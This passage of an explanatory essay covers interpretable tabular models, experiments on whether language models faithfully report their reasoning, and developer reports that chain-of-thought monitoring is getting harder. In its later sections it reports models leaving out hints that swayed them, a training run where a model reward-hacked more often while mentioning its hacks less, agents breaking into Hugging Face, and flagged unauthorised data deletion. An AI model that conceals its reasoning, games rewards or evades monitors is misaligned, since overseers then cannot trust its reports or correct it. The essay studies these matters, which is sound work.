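| Logistic regression | 10.8 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Averaged over all 386 comparisons, the explainable boosting machine was about 3.5 points behind the pretrained model but only 1.1 behind boosted trees. Rudin's claim that the trade-off is a myth was therefore nearly right for boosted trees, the usual black box for tabular data when she made it, but is less accurate for the pretrained models that have appeared since. Interpretable models also differ a good deal in performance. Logistic regression, which gives each column a single weight, was about five points behind the explainable boosting machine.

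These averages could be too high or too low for a particular operator. Eisenberg and colleagues gave each model at most 1,600 rows to learn from, and pretrained models do especially well on small tables. Prior Labs acknowledges that carefully tuned conventional networks still lead on its largest datasets and on those where the test cases come from a different group or a later period, as when a lender uses last year's borrowers to judge next year's. But TabPFN-3.5 beat TabICLv2 in 80 per cent of comparisons on TALENT, so the gap to the newest models is probably wider than the table shows.

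Sometimes a simple model performs almost as well as a complex one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models on 88,413 survey respondents. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, scored 0.8430 and the best pretrained model scored 0.8440, where 1 is perfect. The interpretable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for everyone, and the pretrained one took 19 minutes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues found that their own additive model ranked in the top third of the methods on TALENT, and that its additive structure helped when the test cases differed from the training cases.

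Researchers are also using pretrained models to improve interpretable ones. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of TabPFN to identify which combinations of columns mattered, then added four of them to an explainable boosting machine. On a collection of small datasets with numerical outcomes, the improved model had an average rank of about 2.3, where 1 is best. The boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 3.3, and TabPFN averaged 1.6.

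Some models counted as interpretable in these comparisons are hard to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the maps for pairs of columns are often too jagged for anyone to check against what is known about the subject. Koike replaced each map with a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models without pairs, and approached the accuracy of models with the jagged maps.

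An operator has to try several interpretable models before concluding that none performs well enough. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best on it.

On tabular data, simple models usually perform only a few points worse than complex ones, and the operator can measure the gap on its own data before choosing. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on the decision. A hospital might reasonably give up readable curves to catch more heart disease. Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models, since officials have to account for their decisions to citizens.

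### Doing the same job for different reasons

Suppose somebody shows that Ana's bank could replace its 800 decision trees with a points-based scorecard and lose no accuracy. The bank would then find it hard to defend using the trees. But Ana would still not know why the trees rejected her application, and the scorecard might have approved it.

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. In the test by Angelino and colleagues, COMPAS misclassified 34.0 per cent of defendants and the rule lists misclassified 33.5 per cent. Two models that answer yes or no disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. COMPAS and the rule lists would disagree on 0.5 per cent of defendants if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, and on 67.5 per cent if their mistakes did not overlap at all. Given these error rates, fidelity, the share of defendants on whom they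 agree, could be anywhere from 32.5 to 99.5 per cent.

In the heart-disease study, the interpretable model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained models, although all the models scored almost the same. A larger Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model, but the reasons for refusing a particular person can also vary more from one model in the set to another.

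To describe what a complex model does, a researcher can fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model trained to imitate the complex model's outputs rather than to predict the real results. Researchers judge a surrogate by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the complex model's on new cases. A good surrogate therefore copies the complex model's mistakes. If the bank's trees refuse people who would have repaid, the surrogate refuses them too, whereas a good replacement for the trees would approve them.

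The two tests are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* built predictors from a black box's explanations alone. The best used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the input columns, and reached an AUC of 0.895, close to the interpretable model's 0.900. The study concludes that an accurate black box with explanations attached works well. But those AUC figures measure how well the explanations predict real outcomes, which is a test of replacement, and don't show that the explanation given to any one person matches what the black box did. During development, the study also caught a programming error that reversed every explanation from another method, LIME, so that factors pushing a prediction up appeared to push it down. The reversed explanations predicted the black box's own outputs less well than always guessing the average output.

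A simple rule may describe how a model handles one case even when no simple rule describes the whole model. Eisenberg and colleagues fitted a single linear rule to a pretrained model's predictions on each of ten datasets, and these rules were right in about 76 per cent of cases on average. When they added a correction for each new case, fitted to similar past cases, accuracy rose to about 90 per cent. They then used the corrected rule itself to make the prediction, so its weights produced the score. However, the weights do not explain how the pretrained network selects the similar cases.

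An operator can adopt a simple model like this for future decisions but cannot use it to explain decisions a complex model has already informed. A Wisconsin judge consulted a COMPAS score before sentencing Eric Loomis. A three-rule list as accurate as COMPAS would not have shown Loomis why COMPAS rated him a high risk.

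## Experiments on how language models describe their own reasoning

Loomis could not ask COMPAS for its reasons, but people can ask a language model, and it will nearly always give some. If its answer is that its reasoning was too complex to explain, people can rely on that answer only if the model can identify how it reached its decision. Researchers have run many experiments since 2023 that bear on whether models can do this.

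### Explaining is a separate computation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running its whole network over the text so far to choose each one. Suppose a bank gives a model Ana's file and the model writes "refuse". When a clerk asks why, the network runs again over text that now includes the refusal. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees that this later computation uses whatever produced the refusal. The model may only be constructing a plausible reason from the file and the answer, as a stranger could.

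An accurate explanation is still possible, because the network keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them when it generates later ones, but only experiments can show whether it uses them this way.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a model's account of its reasoning apparently did not match how it reached the answer. Researchers at the company, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One roughly estimated the total, at about 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

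Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. The model's reply justifies the answer well, since anyone can check 95 by carrying the 1, but it is false as an explanation of how the model got the answer. The method the researchers found takes only a few sentences to describe, so a reply that the sum was too complex to explain would also have been misleading. The researchers caution that their technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

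### Models that plead complexity

Researchers do not appear to have documented a case in which a model told them its reasoning was too complex to explain and they checked whether this was true. In experiments, models have mostly given simple but false explanations, like the one about carrying, or explanations that leave out the real cause. The closest behavior to claiming complexity is refusing to answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to answer questions about their internal states, and that versions trained not to refuse did better.

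Few experiments gave models much opportunity to say a decision was too complex to explain. Eftekharizadeh's prompt for explanations ended with the word "Because", which almost forces the model to give a reason. Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots claim complexity in ordinary use.

### Hints planted in the question

To find out whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher needs to know what caused the answer. One way is to ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher can check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

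Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added biases, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models' answers followed the bias but their written reasoning did not mention it. In 2025 Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought as they work towards an answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

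Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often. The rate also depended on the hint and on how Young measured disclosure. For the stricter measure, another model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint to reach its answer. The looser measure counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and three other models voted on the remaining cases.

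| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed (stricter measure) | Disclosed (looser measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

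The two measures differ by more than 40 points for the professor hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's view but gives a separate argument for the same option could pass only the looser test. The low figure for the earlier conversation may also be partly an artefact. That hint changed only 650 answers in 5,976 runs, so a larger share of those changes could have happened by chance, with no influence to disclose.

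DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this experiment, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model. None of these figures is therefore a general rate at which language models disclose their reasons.

A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. Explanations that models give afterwards can mention such influences even less often. Eftekharizadeh told small models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three of them pick it 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth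 in 6.4 per cent. These models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, and their explanations were cut off at 48 tokens, so larger models with more room might do better.

In all these experiments, the models left out a simple cause. "An expert said so" would have fully explained why the answer changed. A model's failure to explain an answer is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is complicated.

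### Why transcripts cannot settle the matter

Suppose an expert's opinion changes a model's answer, but the model's explanation never mentions the expert. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the opinion, or it may have used it and left it out of the text. Eftekharizadeh argues that the transcript would look the same in both cases, so researchers cannot tell them apart by reading more transcripts. They have to examine and alter the computation itself.

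Even then, it is easy to misread the results. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the explanation's predicted wording by 0.194 on the scale used. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. The first shift therefore doesn't show that the model was drawing on the original cause, because states copied from almost any other run would have disturbed the explanation about as much, whatever the expert had said.

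Another test altered the model's internal states along a direction fitted to encode which option the expert had named. This clearly affected the explanation in the most promising model, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. A fourth model, added later, passed one version of the test, but the real and scrambled alterations differed in size, which weakens the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments have not established that the explanations use the cue, which is not proof that they ignore it.

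### Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

Planted hints work as a test only while they influence models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect better models to stop being influenced, and propose a test that does not rely on tricking them. A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They started with real records, such as a description of a patient, and asked a model for a yes-or-no judgment and an explanation. They then picked a second record that differed from the first in no more than two entries. A different model, the predictor, saw both records and the first judgment, and had to guess what the original model would decide about the second. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The improvement in its accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Because a predictor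 that is already right 90 per cent of the time has little room to improve, they divided the gain by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A value of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative value means it made predictions less accurate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35 per cent.

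Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records, using five predictors. The records covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Explanations improved predictions on average for every model, with normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. They helped most with diabetes (42.8 per cent) and least with the moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent), where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

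Explanations misled all five predictors in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with the other listed models in between. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

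This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues object in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that tests which alter a model's input are unreliable, because models give different answers from run to run and react to trivial changes such as a missing comma. Using real records avoids some of the oddities of artificial inputs. Mayne and colleagues also measured how much the randomness mattered. For one model, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer could have reached a normalized gain of 77.8 per cent, while the explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall was due to something other than randomness.

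The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from the explanations, while the weaker three gained 11 or 12. Without an explanation, the predictors far too often expected the judgment to change, and part of the gain came from correcting this. Even with the explanations, predictions about most models were wrong roughly one time in five.

### Explanations written by someone else

A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average normalized gains for the three best models in each family.

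| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, models explained themselves better than another model explained them, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. The Gemma models do not write a chain of thought first, so their advantage cannot come from rereading one.

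The advantage is consistent but small, and there is a more ordinary explanation for it. A model that associates chest pain with heart disease may rely on that association both when it makes a diagnosis and when it explains the diagnosis. Its explanation would then help to predict its behaviour even if it had not observed its own computation. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, similarly suggest that when models describe their preferences fairly well without special training, the same common sense may shape both their choices and their reports.

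Other models' explanations matter more for complexity claims. They provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of a model's own explanations, although the models that wrote them had no access to its workings. If a model said that a decision like these was too complex to explain, another model could probably write an explanation almost as useful as the first model's own would have been.

### Reports that change with the wording

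Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested models' reports about their internal states rather than their reasons. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could use a tool described as clearing internal buffers and returning the system to a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded.

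After a model used the tool, its next rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect in all four models. The description mattered most, producing the full drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. The effect remained in two of the four models even when they were told to ignore such language and report only on their progress.

This doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, who measured whether explanations of decisions help with nearby cases, because a report can contain some information and still be influenced by suggestion. Szeider also allows that the wording may have changed some internal state that the ratings then described accurately. Even then, the ratings would be a bad guide to how the task was going. "My reasoning is too complex to explain" is likewise a report about an internal state. Operators usually write a model's instructions,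 so they could prompt such a report on purpose, or by accident with a few phrases about sophisticated analysis.

### The dispute over privileged access

Lindsey tested more directly whether models can detect their own states by altering those states. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity as it processed text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and treated the difference as a representation of "all caps". He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added this pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

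Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers, detected the injected concept and named it about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the right strength and the right layer of the network. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says the models still usually fail. He adds that other details in their replies, such as how the injected thought felt, may be invented.

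Several groups soon challenged the result, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) summarises their objections. Injections may push a model towards answering "yes" to any question. Models can detect that something has happened far more reliably than they can identify what it was. They also struggle to distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading, so they may be reacting to a general sense that something is odd.

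Others have defended parts of the finding. *Latent Introspection* replies in its 2026 discussion of the term that changing the text also changes the internal states, so a model that confuses the two may have access to the change and be wrong only about its source. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a path inside a model from the injection to the answer. The injected concept activates features that suppress those that would otherwise produce the default answer "No". This is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "yes", although the paper acknowledges that the setting is highly artificial.

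Ferrara then asked eight smaller models, with up to 15 billion weights, whether someone had altered their computation. Their answers had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. But in two of the models, a simple classifier applied to their internal activity detected the alterations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy, so a model can contain information about its own state and fail to report it. This does not refute Lindsey's result, because these models are probably much smaller than Claude Opus.

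Even on the most generous interpretation, a model that detects an injected word one time in five is far from being able to identify why a loan application failed.

### Training models to report accurately

Training may correct a model's failure to report how it makes decisions. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character's hidden preferences consisted of five weights, for qualities such as noise and price. They never trained the model to describe these weights. Partway through training, its choices already matched the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. After further training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

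For a time, then, the model followed a rule with five numbers in it but could not state the rule. Its poor descriptions did not mean the rule was complex. The researchers could also tell which models reported accurately by checking whether the same parts of the network mattered for choosing and for describing. They did this in one narrow setting, and among the Qwen models they trained, only the largest learned to report accurately.

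In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state how their answers would change if a cue were removed from the question. The training examples described how the model behaved at an earlier stage, and its behaviour then shifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time in three tasks. The method worked only when training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. If such methods carry over to commercial systems, an operator may be able to improve a model's poor explanations of its own decisions.

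### What a model's own complexity claim is worth

People can recognise a friend's face and honestly say they don't know how they did it, whether or not a scientist could explain the process. Similarly, a model that replied "I cannot tell how I reached this answer" would often be right. "It is too complex to explain" goes further because it gives a reason for the failure, and the experiments offer little evidence that models can identify that reason. Models failed to report even simple influences on their answers, such as a one-sentence hint or a rule with five weights.

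Perfect introspection would not be enough either. Observing every step of its computation would show a model that the computation was long, but not whether a short description matched most of its decisions. Finding that out requires a search for such a description, and a model that has only answered a question about Ana's file has not done one.

The claim that a decision is too complex to explain also gives readers nothing to check. If a model's explanation is that it refused Ana because of her debts, a reader can predict that it would approve her if she owed less, and test that prediction. The complexity claim supports no predictions about other applicants, so its simulatability gain would presumably be close to zero. That makes it less useful than an ordinary self-explanation, even though those are sometimes badly misleading.

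A clerk who receives such a reply should therefore give it almost no weight as evidence about the decision. The clerk would do better to look for a counterfactual explanation by running the model several times on altered copies of Ana's file, in a fresh conversation each time.

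## What AI developers report about reasoning that is getting harder to read

A chatbot's user usually sees only its reply. The company that built the model can also read its chain of thought and have a second model search it for signs of misconduct. *Monitorability* is how well either reader can tell what the model is doing and why. OpenAI once described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published evidence that their strongest models were becoming harder to monitor this way.

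### Why the text can stop showing the work

The model chooses each token by running a network with a fixed number of layers. A long calculation needs more steps than one run provides, so the model writes intermediate results in its chain of thought and uses them to produce later tokens. The chain of thought is informative largely because the model needs it for such calculations.

Models need to write out less of their reasoning when they can do more in a single run. Better training may be enough, much as a practised student stops writing out the carrying in a sum. Developers can also use a looped design, also called recurrent depth, in which the network sends its intermediate numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If 50 layers run four times, the model does 200 layers' worth of computation between one readable token and the next. More radical designs could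 do without written reasoning altogether. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, knew of no confirmed use of either kind of design in a leading model.

A model's reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language, since training may reward right answers whether or not people can follow the reasoning. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. The report included plain-language translations beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

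Even readable reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. The model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards, as seems to happen in some experiments with planted hints. Producing more tokens may also help the model by giving it more computation, although readers can learn little about that computation from the words.

### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results OpenAI published with the model, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

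To measure this, OpenAI had Astra perform a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Its score is how often it spots the behaviour when it is present, multiplied by how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor with rates of 80 and 90 per cent would score 72.

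Monitors that read the chain of thought, alone or with everything else, scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most text lengths. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra. Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought scores arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

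The gap remained in two settings, one of which involved health questions. Changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent argument for the new answer. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did, and in this case they revealed more about the change than its chain of thought did.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this before the release with competition mathematics problems, graded by how long they take people to solve. AISI also tested how well the model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. OpenAI ran a similar test, with instructions such as using only lower-case letters. This ability matters because a chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can control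 its form when told to.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of problems solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

AISI warned that the 30.9 minutes might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), AISI later reported, in December, that Astra could solve without written reasoning problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model it had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes.

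AISI read Astra's raw chain of thought and found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases that had no clear meaning, though people could still generally understand it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside innocent-looking text on problems hard enough to require written reasoning.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind gave a milder account of Gemini 4 Argon in October. As Davies and Bearman quote it, the company called monitoring Argon "more challenging compared to past models" but described the chain of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". It also judged that, after accounting for length, Argon has no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

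That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Argon may be no worse than its predecessor and still have a great deal of such control. Vincent Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of it than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Cheng also quotes an experiment from the Argon report that bears on the cause. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any product, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written thoughts as well as its answers. Signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent rarer. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per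 cent by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. The model learned not to mention its hacks because of how Google had set up the training, not because the hacks had become harder to describe.

Anthropic's published evidence is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that the company raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, in system cards from June and September. Claude Mythos 5.1 showed "slightly increased" control over its chain of thought compared with an earlier Mythos model, when Anthropic used the prompt that worked best. Anthropic's automated audits also still find some unfaithful reasoning, though the problem seems to be shrinking in more powerful models. A model can apparently get better at controlling its chain of thought even as that chain of thought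 becomes more faithful.

### The reported loop in Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had partly developed the model with a technique that can make AI more capable while obscuring its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but according to Gizmodo he did not go into detail or deny that OpenAI had used the technique. OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that Astra's thinking does not happen in a hidden layer. It said the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

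Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability had fallen because the models had become more intelligent, not because their architecture had changed. OpenAI's claim in the system card is narrower. The company is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it does not say the same about Astra's ability to work without one.

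Architecture seems to affect how well models reason without written text. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that this ability improves when the underlying network is better at predicting text, and also after some changes in architecture. A model's control over its chain of thought can increase with training on text that other models wrote, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

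In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. If better prediction accounts for most of the change, every developer that improves its models will face the same problem, whereas a developer could decide not to use a loop if that is the main cause. OpenAI could say how much each contributed to Astra, but outsiders cannot work it out from what it has published.

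### How much of this is complexity

These statements are a kind of complexity claim, since the developers are saying that people will learn less about a model's reasons from reading its reasoning. They are more credible than most such claims because they hurt the companies that make them. OpenAI was advertising Astra as its best-aligned model on the day it made the disclosure, which Davies and Bearman note attracted significant scrutiny. AISI's separate tests also found large increases in the two abilities that worried OpenAI.

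OpenAI's claim, however, is much narrower than "too complex to explain". Most of the drop came from Astra writing less, and a decision with little written reasoning may have been simple. Even if Astra wrote little, a bank that used it to screen loans could still change the debts in Ana's application and see whether the answer changed.

Saying that a model is hard to read because it is so intelligent also flatters the developer, whose own decisions are part of the cause. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and whether training puts pressure on the chain of thought. Reversing some of these choices would mean a large sacrifice. A company that gave up better text prediction, for example, would lose much of what makes its models useful. Keeping training pressure off the chain of thought seems to require less sacrifice, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant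 direct pressure on Astra's.

Few outsiders can check any of this, because developers mostly don't share the raw chain of thought. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. AISI found that even the reasoning summaries that OpenAI gives users were missing in up to 80 per cent of cases on long simulated hacking tasks.

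The developers keep the text private because rivals could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Those may be good reasons for secrecy, but they would apply equally to a chain of thought that was easy to follow.

### What the developers disclose

Davies and Bearman audited what the three companies had published up to mid-October 2026. They reasoned that monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if the chain of thought exists and the model needs it, people can read it, it matches the model's computation, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and reading the text adds something to watching the model's actions. They chose one indicator for each condition from 21 candidates.

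| Indicator | What it covers | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Raw reasoning and relevant design details | Limited sharing with some evaluators |
| Naturalness | Whether a person can follow the text | All three report on it; Google DeepMind follows the proposed 0-to-4 scale |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the computation | Nobody reports the full set of tests |
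| Detection | How much harmful behaviour monitors miss | All three report results, on different tests |
| Uplift | How much the text adds to watching actions | All three report it, with different tasks and measures |

All three companies received full marks for disclosing uplift and partial marks for the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible, because each has been reported by at least one developer. This is slightly generous, as no company has fully reported more than one.

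The gap on faithfulness matters most to someone who wants the reasons for a decision. A company can show that its model's text is fluent and that its monitor catches sabotage without showing that the text gives the real reasons. Google DeepMind does not systematically report on faithfulness in its safety reports, though its researchers have studied it elsewhere. Each company uses its own tests, so readers cannot compare their figures. Davies and Bearman worked from public documents and recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification body.

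### Evidence that outsiders could understand but not publish

Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, show how secrecy differs from complexity. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could accelerate other developers.

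METR's staff had read that evidence, understood it and derived a figure from it, so complexity cannot have been the reason for redacting it. Readers who see only the redacted pages have to take METR's word for the conclusion, just as they would if the evidence had been incomprehensible. But the redacted material concerned the pace of research, so it does not show whether Anthropic can read its models' reasoning.

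The other review, from October, comes closer to that question. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misbehaviour. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that were left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

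Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic said that it would generally seek to share information about a model's architecture with outside evaluators when that information is highly relevant to assessing risk, but that such information "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks". This is a commercial and security argument, and people can dispute it when an operator makes it openly. A court or regulator can deal with a secret document by limiting who sees it, but that would not help if nobody understood what the document meant.

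### Whether to release a less readable model

OpenAI argued that it could release Astra because the model behaves better than its predecessor, Sol, and it treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had a monitor flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

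A model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags without behaving any better. But these flags concerned actions, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol in OpenAI's other tests, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Astra also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The reduction in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned this, but that check relies on Astra writing down its suspicions.

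Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that the reported looped design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had led one of the investigations into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and said that not having the agents' chains of thought would have greatly undermined it. Korbak defended OpenAI's account of the cause but was "deeply worried" about losing the chain of thought and saw no good substitute for it.

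A year earlier, in July 2025, Pachocki and others from OpenAI, Greenblatt's organisation Redwood, and rival developers signed a paper on monitorability, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). It asked companies to report on monitorability and to weigh it alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. OpenAI did report on it. It is harder to judge how heavily OpenAI weighed the result, because it released Astra anyway.

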